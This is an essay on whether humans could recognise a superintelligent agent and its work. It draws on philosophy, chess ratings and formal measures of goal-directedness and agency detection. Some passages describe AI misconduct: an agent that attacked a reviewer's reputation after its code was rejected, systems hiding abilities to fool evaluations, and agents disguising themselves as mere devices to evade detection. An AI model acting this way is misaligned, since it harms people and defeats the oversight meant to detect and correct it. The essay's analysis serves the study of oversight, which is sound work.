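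Goumas and colleagues describe another animal that fails to respond to a much more intelligent one for reasons unrelated to the difference in intelligence. The heart rate of marine iguanas in the Galápagos rises when they see a native predatory bird. They show no such stress when a person approaches, even if people have caught them before. Large mammals reached the islands only recently, so the iguanas' ancestors had no need to fear them. Deer are also much less intelligent than humans, but some avoid hunting areas during the hunting season.

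People do have the idea that things can be made, and they tend to apply it too widely. In a study described in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, most seven- and eight-year-olds preferred to explain the green of plants by its purpose, but didn't explain the green of emeralds that way. People have also recognised structures as built without knowing who could have built them. An Old English poem calls the ruins of Roman buildings the work of giants.

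But people who have the idea do not always use it correctly. For centuries, many Europeans believed that the prehistoric stone axes they dug up were thunderbolts that had fallen from the sky. They knew what an axe was, and the makers' technology was no better than their own, but they knew of no people who made axes from stone. Scholars came to recognise the objects as tools partly by comparing them with stone tools still in use in the Americas. This case is better evidence than Urban's chimpanzee that people could mistake a superintelligence's work for something natural, because it happened to people. It also suggests that they can correct the mistake when they find something to compare the work with.

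The chimpanzee is a particularly poor guide to what would happen if a superintelligence told people what it had done. People cannot tell a chimpanzee that they built the skyscraper, just as they cannot warn ants about a road. If a machine said it had caused last week's storm, people might not believe it or understand how it was possible, but they would understand the claim. So the example doesn't establish Urban's strongest conclusion, that we could not understand that the machine did it, however hard it tried to tell us.

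The chimpanzee comparison supports the more limited conclusion that observers may be good at recognising an agent they can watch and still fail to recognise its work when it is out of sight. People's skill at reading one another's faces and movements is therefore little reason to expect them to notice an agent with no face or body.

Defenders of Urban, like defenders of the ant analogy, can reply that people may lack some further concept. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory offers some support. They argue that human thought differs in kind from that of other animals because of an increase in how much information the brain can process. In one experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned to open a puzzle box by copying one or two steps, but only children managed a three-step solution. A further increase might produce another difference in kind, between AI and people. Vinding (2020),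 in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replies that human thought is already general enough for people to understand a good deal about much more capable minds.

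## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

Most comparisons between people and a superintelligence assume that minds lie on a single scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees above ants and people above chimpanzees. If the scale continues far enough, a mind could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, and people would understand it as little as chimpanzees understand people. Several writers, including Vinding, think human understanding is already too advanced for that comparison to work.

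### One scale for all minds

Urban draws the scale as a staircase, on which a machine two steps above us would be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. In a passage of his essay quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he adds that a machine on the second-highest step "would be to us as we are to ants".

Urban argues in Wait But Why that human understanding has a ceiling. He imagines chimpanzees that live for a million years while the best human teachers try to teach them enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator. He is sure they would fail, because their brains cannot learn anything so complex. People are closely related to chimpanzees, and Urban finds it hard to believe that evolution removed every such limit in the last few million years. He concludes that there should be something people could never learn either, however long they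 had and however good their teachers were.

In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that people picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other humans. On his scale, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and most of the scale lies above Einstein. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts with at most minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. He also thinks evolution left a lot of room for improvement, since human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

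The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, but Hofstadter may have been thinking of what people could achieve. People with similar brains can differ greatly in what they achieve, which supports Hofstadter. It also supports Urban's view that a small change in the brain produced the gap between chimpanzees and people, and that another could produce one just as large.

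A single scale also has to combine abilities that don't always go together. Vinding notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and beat them at some video games. When each of two minds is better at something, their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. A superintelligence would rank above people on almost any weighting, because it would be better at nearly everything, but the ranking wouldn't show how far above. Urban's "two steps" has a definite meaning only if the steps have a height, and he gives no unit for measuring it.

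### Steps that happen only once

Vinding argues that two of the differences between chimpanzees and modern people are steps "from zero to one", which no later mind can repeat. One is symbolic language, which lets people build up and pass on knowledge about things they cannot see. People went from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets very accurately, and a greater mind could improve those predictions only slightly. The other is technology that accumulates. Some animals shape simple tools, but only people improve on their ancestors' inventions.

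Both steps happened mainly between early and modern humans, as culture accumulated. If Vinding is right about this, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to what a better brain would achieve by itself.

Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have learned a lot about minds from computer science, psychology and the study of animals, so he concludes that we can understand much about minds far more capable than our own.

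The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar argument from physics. He imagines that our descendants have turned the solar system into a computer. People today can calculate how much computing it could do over the sun's lifetime. They also know that a network of such computers would face delays, because no signal travels faster than light. Naam expects different patterns of information inside the computer to compete for its finite resources, and thinks game theory and evolutionary theory could describe that competition.

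Hanson and Naam show that we could know what kind of thing a superintelligence is, which is more than a chimpanzee knows about us, but not that we could understand its plans. Similarly, an engineer can calculate how much data a laptop holds without knowing what its owner has written on it.

It is also hard to know that language was the last step from zero to one, even though that particular step can't happen again. An observer studying apes before humans existed might have expected language to be only a larger set of calls. A future mind might keep thousands of interacting causes in view at once, or copy a whole train of thought directly into another mind. Nobody can say in advance whether either ability would be a new kind of understanding or more of the old kind. But one past step is weak evidence that another is coming, so Vinding can fairly ask for further reason to expect one.

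The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the scale in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. Modern people are biologically similar to ancient people, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, so they are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to increase human capability in the same way.

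Tools do this only as long as people control them, and much of the debate about superintelligence is about that control. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to leave people far behind in relatively few real-world tasks, because many outcomes, such as election results, depend partly on chance. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 suggest that mathematics may be one of the few. But specialists could follow the 3SUM proof soon after Claude found it, so being far behind at finding proofs didn't stop them from understanding this one.

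### Measuring the gap in chess

Chess provides the unit that the staircase lacks. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the weaker player's rating is d points lower, their expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

With equal ratings, d is zero and each player can expect half a point. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the expected score is 1/57, or about 1.7 per cent. That could mean three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins.

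Vinding used these ratings in 2020 to test the idea that all humans are close together on the scale. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at about 3600. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than 2,500 points, while the gap between the best human and perfect play is only about 700, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's picture.

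The figures have changed since then. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports that Carlsen still led the world in December 2026, but with a rating of 2804, his lowest since November 2010. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses Friedel's estimate that an essentially unbeatable machine would be rated about 4000. That is about 1,200 points above Carlsen, who would be expected to score about one point in a thousand games against it. On this estimate, the gap between the best human and an unbeatable machine would be considerably larger than Vinding thought, though still less than half the gap between a beginner and Carlsen.

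Human chess players sometimes beat much stronger human opponents. According to ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026), a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If Esipenko's rating was about 2700, Liukasemsarn's expected score under the Elo formula was less than 1 per cent. Such upsets are probably rarer against the strongest engines, which seldom make the kind of mistake that lets a much weaker player win.

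However, the rating for perfect play is very uncertain. Elo ratings compare players who face each other, and people rarely play the top engines on equal terms. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one variant of chess and 3829 for another. Pohl (2026), who tests engines, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 but calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks there are no realistic human ratings for machines this strong.

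Estimates of the rating of perfect chess play also vary widely with the method used. KWRegan, in *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, notes that the average error per move falls almost linearly as human ratings rise. Extending the line to zero error gives a rating between 3200 and 3400, which is below the ratings engines already have. Another method rates an engine that searches 20 half-moves ahead at 2894 and adds 66.3 points for each further half-move. Most games end within 80 half-moves, so searching the remaining 60 gives 2894 + 60 × 66.3, or about 6,870. If that were right, there would be far more room above Carlsen than below him, and Yudkowsky's picture would fit chess well. But the gains from searching deeper probably shrink, especially if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe.

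Vinding also points out that chess computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating Kasparov. This suggests that human chess ability spans a wide range, but the slow progress may mostly reflect how programmers approached the problem. In 2017, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play within hours, though it used thousands of specialised chips.

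### Giving the human an extra piece

Another way to measure the gap is by the size of the handicap the engine can give. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and its developers have adapted versions of it to start games without a knight, a rook or the queen.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Fast | 3–7 |
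| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | An hour, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
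| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Its queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus a second a move | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change in Leela's results between its matches against them to a new network, specialised for handicap games. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) explains that the developers trained this network on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. It therefore learned to beat people from a losing position as well as to play good chess. A few months of training greatly changed what the program could do, which is a reason not to judge minds by how similar their designs are.

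The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the handicap programs, doesn't think they succeed only because of human weaknesses. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he argues that a side with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because having eight pieces against nine is better than having four against five. According to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025), scoring two points out of 16 against a top engine would be an achievement even for Nakamura, then the world number two. He scored only that many with an extra knight.

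People do much better with more time. In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman reported that Benjamin won his slow match by one point and that Caruana, a much stronger player, lost heavily at blitz the day after it ended. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook in a slow game, and about 2600 with an extra knight. It also estimates that humans play about 600 points better in slow games than at blitz against the rook-odds version. So Carlsen, given hours to think and an extra knight, should beat this version of Leela. However, Leela was playing at blitz speed on a single home computer and might do better on a faster machine.

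Even a large advantage is hard to use against a much stronger player. In Jerusalem, players who started with an extra rook won only with accuracy scores of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with scores above 90. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong finished ahead. Leela often kept the position closed, so its opponents could not see how to win without giving back some of their extra material.

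Chess can't show how much room there is above human intelligence in general, because its rules limit how well anyone can play and other tasks have different limits. Ordinary people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so there is no room above them. At multiplying ten-digit numbers, a calculator is far faster and more accurate than an unaided person. Nobody knows what perfect play would be in politics, or whether the idea makes sense there. People outside a chess tournament can also use computers and ask for help.

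Winning is also different from understanding. The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position that the other side has no way to enter. A person can see this quickly by checking that every entry square is covered. Stockfish, which would beat any human, failed to detect the fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. People might hope to understand some of what a superintelligence does in the same way, by using a general idea in place of an enormous amount of calculation.

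### Can people understand anything that has an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that some systems become universal after a small change. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any whole number. A computer with a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold when people became able to create new explanations. If so, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with machines. He likens the claim that part of the world can be explained, but never to us, to belief in the supernatural.

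This answers part of Urban's argument. If a small change can produce universality, it doesn't matter that people and chimpanzees are close relatives. People also haven't failed any equivalent of Urban's million-year lesson, and people with much the same brains as the first farmers worked out quantum mechanics.

But being universal at one task doesn't make a system universal at all of them. For example, numerals can express any whole number but can't write out the square root of two exactly. A person could also carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding what it does, so Deutsch needs a further argument to get from computing anything to understanding anything. He would point to people's impressive record of inventing explanations when the old ones failed, but that record covers only the problems people have solved so far.

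Limits of time and memory matter even if Deutsch is right in principle. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. They could never finish an explanation ten times that long, even if every sentence was easy. A thousand people could divide it between them, but none would understand the whole unless somebody found a much shorter version. Nobody has found one for the 262-move chess endgame, which is a reason to doubt that a shorter version exists for everything that deserves to be called an explanation.

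Deutsch could reply that people might live longer or add artificial memory to their brains. But people who have to respond to a superintelligence next year will have roughly the lifespans and memories they have now, so for them a practical ceiling could be as serious as an absolute one. The handicap games show how much extra time can help people and how badly they do without it, and a superintelligence that thought and acted quickly would leave them little time to think.

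### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some truths are permanently closed to us. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or theory. A monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, but electrons are still real. McGinn saw no reason to assume that human minds are open to everything. Cognitive closure is a stronger condition than strong cognitive uncontainability, which a good teacher might remove.

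McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences, but that people cannot form a concept of it. He argued that neither introspection nor studying the brain leads to this property. Through introspection, people find experiences but nothing that connects them to neurons. When people study the brain, the concepts they invent to explain neurons and chemical reactions are only about more things of the same kind.

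Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017) answered McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They distinguish having a correct theory from grasping it intuitively. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but physicists have an accurate theory of it, which navigation satellites depend on. In their view, McGinn shows at most that an explanation of consciousness might never feel satisfying to us, but people could still discover and confirm one.

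In a later paper with Taner Edis, *The end of science?* (2020), they argued that a person with tools is not bound by the limits of an unaided brain. People extend their minds with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and one another, and they can keep combining these in new ways. Anyone who claims that a problem is beyond human understanding would therefore have to show that no combination will ever help.

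That is probably too much to ask, because nobody could check every possible combination. If the tool is an AI system and people can only consult its theory, they may know the right answers without understanding the theory, much as they do with the endgame table. Vlerick and Boudry would still be right that people have access to the truth, but that access would depend on the system reporting it accurately.

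For recognising an agent, access of this kind is often enough. An accountant can use a reliable statistical test for invented figures without an intuitive grasp of why it works. McGinn's conclusion also doesn't rule out noticing a mind whose deepest facts are closed to us. Even if nobody can ever explain why brains produce experience, people can tell whether a neighbour is awake.

### Thoughts that nobody could interpret

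Davidson's account of action allows an observer to miss that anyone has acted, but he was much more sceptical about minds we could never understand. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered whether there could be a language that nobody could translate into ours. He suggested that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. If sounds never fit any beliefs or wishes we can identify, we have no reason to call them sentences.

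Davidson saw that this was too quick, since it comes close to making translation into a familiar language the test of whether something is a language. So he considered a case with an intermediary. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that it can translate Plutonian, which we can't. This seems to be evidence of a language beyond us, but it depends on our translation of what the Saturnian said. If the Saturnian appears to be describing a language we could never translate, Davidson thought, we should wonder whether we have translated Saturnian correctly.

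He added a general argument about interpretation. To work out what a speaker means, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true, because otherwise we have nothing to connect their words to. We can easily interpret someone who says "rain" when it rains, but not someone who is wrong about nearly everything. So we can make sense of disagreement only with someone we already agree with about a great deal, and a mind that shares nothing with ours gives us nothing to interpret.

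However, people can have evidence that something is language before they can translate it. Scholars have not deciphered Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but they are confident that it is writing because its signs recur in patterns and many of the tablets look like accounts with readable numerals. Davidson could reply that scholars know the writers were human and expect to be able to read the script if they find enough of it. The failure to interpret Linear A so far doesn't show that it is uninterpretable. Still, the example shows that people can have good evidence of thought while understanding very little of its content.

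Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson confused what exists with what we could recognise. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They can talk and know many ordinary facts, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If nobody else existed, one of them could still sensibly and correctly think that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, and a companion who used Davidson's argument to dismiss that thought would be wrong. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position relative to some greater mind.

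Nagel seems right that things could exist that we cannot understand. Gödel's theorem would still be true even if nobody left could follow it. But Davidson's point about evidence still matters for detection. If we could interpret nothing in a mind's activity, we would have no grounds for treating it as a mind. In that extreme case, a limit on understanding would also be a limit on recognition, and observers would be certain to miss the agent.

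Most superintelligences that people worry about would be less extreme. They would act in our physical world, and many would need energy and materials to reach their goals. Observers might then work out that something was collecting energy, and try to stop it, without knowing what the energy was for. To identify an agent by Dennett's method, observers need to know only enough of its goals and beliefs to predict some of its behaviour better than they could by chance or from physics. For example, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can watch Leela recover from losing a queen and see that it is trying to win.

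Nagel's imaginary people would be in this position if they lived among ordinary adults. They would know that adults build bridges and sign documents on purpose, even if they couldn't understand many of the reasons. They would also miss some actions altogether. If a central bank raised interest rates and the local toy shop closed a year later, they might not realise that anyone's decision had contributed, because they wouldn't know that somebody sets the price of borrowing. They could correct the mistake without mastering economics if they heard, and believed, that some people at a bank had decided to make borrowing cost more.

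## Detecting an agent whose goals are unknown

People can sometimes tell that somebody made an object without knowing what it is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of gleaming metal. Dozens of perfectly meshed gears turn inside it, and large currents flow without resistance through flexible superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know what the machine does but still concludes that an alien intelligence built it. If this reasoning is sound, people could detect a superintelligence long before they understood what it wanted.

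We usually recognise intelligence by its skill at hitting a target, but the visitor doesn't know the target. Yudkowsky answers that the visitor recognises solutions to smaller problems. Gears carry force from one place to another, while most shapes pressed together at random would jam or fly apart. Metal keeps its shape, so a method that works today will still work tomorrow. Builders with many different final goals would have reason to want these things. Anything wanted for this reason, such as energy or durable materials, is an instrumental goal.

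The argument works only if the builder's goals are somewhat consistent over time. An agent that wanted something new and random at every moment would have no use for durable metal, and nobody could tell what it made from a heap of dust. This is a mild condition, because an agent can't carry out a long plan unless it wants roughly the same thing at the end as at the beginning. A more serious limit is that the visitor must be able to see the machinery. The argument doesn't help someone who sees only a jammed brake and not the gears.

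### Objections to the alien machine

Gears can also evolve. Young planthoppers, small jumping insects, have toothed gears that keep their hind legs in time when they leap. A gear is therefore evidence of a process that selects what works, which could be evolution or an agent. The visitor could try to tell which by looking for relatives and ancestors, since evolution works through small inherited changes in things that reproduce. A machine that has no young and resembles nothing simpler nearby is harder to explain by evolution.

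The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that such inferences need assumptions about the designer. One of his examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who drew lots for the order of parties on the ballot. Democrats came first in 40 of 41 draws. If the draws were fair, the chance of at least 40 was about one in 52 billion, but the result is unsurprising if Caputo cheated for his party. The evidence is therefore billions of times more probable if he cheated than if the draws were fair. This likelihood ratio is so high only because we assume that Caputo wanted Democrats to come first. If he had been secretly helping the Republicans, the same record would count against cheating.

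Sober (2007) argues in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* that the theory that an intelligent designer made living things predicts nothing about eyes or wings until somebody adds assumptions about what the designer wanted and could do. The objection applies equally to a superintelligence whose goals are unknown. If it might want anything, it is unclear how probable its involvement would make any event.

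One way to detect an agent whose goal is unknown is to average over the goals it might have. Suppose an observer considers 1,000 goals equally likely. Two hundred of them would lead the agent to collect large amounts of energy, and only one would lead it to build a ring of blue glass. Suppose also that each of these events has a one in 1,000 chance of happening without an agent. Energy collection is then 200 times as probable with an agent as without one, while the glass ring is equally probable either way. The observer therefore gets stronger evidence of an agent from a step that serves many possible goals than from the end result of one of them.

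Sober could fairly ask where the figure of 200 came from. Some of his critics think he demands too much, because people often recognise a purpose without independent evidence that anybody had it. In any case, people would know more about an AI system than about a designer of the universe. They know that computers need electricity, for example, and they may know what the system's makers trained it to do.

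Humans who recognised that a superintelligence was acting could still misjudge its motives. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, notes that security analysts usually reconstruct an attacker's goals from ideology, money or politics. It describes an AI agent that was told to get its code accepted and tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who rejected the code. Analysts could not have predicted this from the usual motives, although removing an obstacle is a familiar instrumental goal.

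The physicist Stephen Wolfram worries instead that people recognise only what resembles their own work. He argues in *A New Kind of Science* that sophisticated computation is common in nature, and that a system seems intelligent to us when its details happen to be similar enough to ours. Archaeological practice gives this view some support. As Wolfram notes, archaeologists often decide whether a rock is a stone tool by comparing it with known tools, and people searching aerial photographs for buildings usually look for straight edges. These methods would miss an unfamiliar kind of artefact. People using them also need to know what nature produces, to avoid false alarms. A perfect twelve-sided salt crystal would be a sign of a craftsman, but a perfect cube would not, because salt naturally forms cubes.

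In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram calls the weather an alien intelligence because he considers its computations as sophisticated as those of human brains, though he adds that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to it. Treating a storm as wanting something doesn't help anyone forecast it, so it fails Dennett's test for an agent. Wolfram's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about how people search for alien intelligence than as a reason to think that agents are everywhere.

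### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to measure how strongly a process steers towards an outcome. Rank every possible outcome by how well it meets the goal, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimisation, in bits, is

log₂(1 / fraction).

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 represents 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further bit halves that fraction. Someone who opens a four-digit lock at the first attempt has achieved about 13.3 bits.

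This measure needs a ranking of outcomes, which an observer of an unknown agent lacks. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so someone who chose the ranking afterwards could put that sequence at the top and give the coin a score of ten bits. An observer who tries 1,024 unrelated rankings should expect about one of them to give ten bits by luck, and so should deduct about ten bits for the search. Ten heads in a row would still be suspicious, because a ranking with all heads at the top is one of the first anybody would try, and the deduction would be small.

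Even an honestly calculated score doesn't show that an agent was responsible, since evolution would score very highly if the goal were flight. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks were possible and how likely the observer thinks each was, so errors in those assumptions can make it misleading.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that says how it responds to each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. The observer works out how probable the behaviour is under each description. If the observer starts with no preference between them, the probability that the system is an agent is

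P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving round a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depended on the kind of square in front of it and its previous move. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent wanted one of the balloons and usually stepped along a shortest path to it.

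| Triangle's path | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent, if the observer allows for changes of goal |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92 per cent |

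The agent could still be recognised after wasting 30 steps, because a simple device would rarely have reached a balloon as hard to get to as the blue one. When the agent changed balloons, the verdict depended on the observer's assumptions. To an observer who assumed that agents never change their minds, the same path looked more like the work of a device.

The observer in these tests knew all four possible goals in advance. A triangle heading for an unmarked square would have matched none of them. Orseau and colleagues describe an extension that covers every goal a computer could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, but nobody can compute it exactly. Their test also does not account for deception, so an agent could pass for a device by running in circles.

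### Scoring goal-directedness

A later measure gives a score in place of a verdict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a mouse that smells cheese to its left or its right and then moves one way or the other. They ask how much better an observer predicts the mouse by supposing that it wants the cheese than by guessing at random. They measure the improvement in nats, a unit in which evidence of x nats multiplies the odds by eˣ. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

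If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. If a mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the odds that it cares about the cheese would typically rise about 47-fold after twenty choices. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, which is appropriate for detection because such consistent avoidance is not accidental.

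When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest goal-directedness score over a class of possible goals. They also prove a result that supports Yudkowsky's argument about gears. If a system affects a distant outcome only through some nearer set of variables, it appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. A system steering towards something next week must therefore also be steering the state of the world tomorrow, so an observer who measures the right part of that state can find evidence of the steering before the plan finishes.

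Calculating the score requires trying out other ways of behaving in the system's environment, so observation alone isn't enough. The score can also be misleadingly low if the system is steering something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals rather than as evidence that there are none.

A low score could also mean that a system is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by calculating

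(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

In one task, a language model had to measure blocks with a slightly unreliable ruler and build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, the score for making full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements, although they measured well when estimating a height was the whole task. The method depends on finding out beforehand what the system can do, so a system that hid its abilities in both tests would seem to be trying its hardest.

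### Can anyone measure agency objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their example, a mouse that goes to the cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese or just the protein in it, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three goals. If two mice compete and one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Working out which requires a model of what each mouse thinks the other will do, and such models quickly become too large to calculate.

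Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. The observer has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to treat as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Depending on these choices, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal. The choice of boundary matters a great deal for a plan dispersed among many people, because an observer would find the plan only by treating them all as one system.

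These arguments are stronger against identifying a particular goal than against detecting that an agent has one. An investigator doesn't need to know whether the mouse wants protein or cheese, as long as both assumptions predict its movements much better than chance. Observers can also state their choices and test the resulting predictions, which is how Dennett dealt with the lectern.

Observers can learn more by changing something than by watching. *Discovering Agents* proposes that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to slow the flow in a pipe fails this test, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, though *Discovering Agents* points out that its designers would have built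 it differently if they had known. Someone who suspected an agent of stopping lorries could send out some empty ones and see whether they also broke down. A clever agent might recognise the trap, but it would then have to sabotage the empty lorries too or reveal that it was targeting only loaded ones.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone could predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming that the agent acts on a model of the world. Prediction is limited because agents with different beliefs can behave identically in every situation observed so far.

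One way round this is to look inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid, and trained small programs to read its internal activity. The programs could recover a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was planning. When the grid contained a key but no door, the key had no use in the task, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour might have wrongly concluded that it wanted keys.

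Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also think that behaviour is not enough. They hold that an agent must be able to change its own rules for processing information in response to what has happened. This excludes thermostats, which only react, and systems that have memory but fixed rules. A chess program that never learns from its games might fail this requirement, even though an opponent can predict it very well by assuming that it wants to win. The requirement may be better suited to questions about moral responsibility than to noticing that something is working against you.

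Researchers have not settled on a method. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done. In the meantime, it points to measures that track agency without defining it, such as the difficulty of tasks that a system completes about half the time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a Functional Intentionality Test that scores a system on several behaviours, including whether it keeps to a goal when people try to divert it. Such tests work on a system that people can question, so they help little when nobody knows the system is there.

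### The limit set by the evidence

However clever the observers are, they can't get more information about a cause from its effects than the effects contain. The computer scientist George Montañez applies this principle to intelligent causes in *Detecting Intelligence*. He describes a chain in which a source S produces artefacts W, and a judge who sees only W makes a guess Ŝ about the source. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

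I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; W),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. If an agent imitates an accident so well that the traces are equally probable either way, the right-hand side is zero. No expert, and no computer of any size, could then do better than chance from those traces.

The limit applies only to the evidence in the chain. Power company engineers who study a list of outage times may be unable to tell sabotage from faults until they see footage from a camera outside the substation. Records of an AI system's internal workings would also be a separate source of evidence. The inequality also shows the risk of relying on summaries, because an investigator who receives only monthly totals can't recover what the daily records contained.

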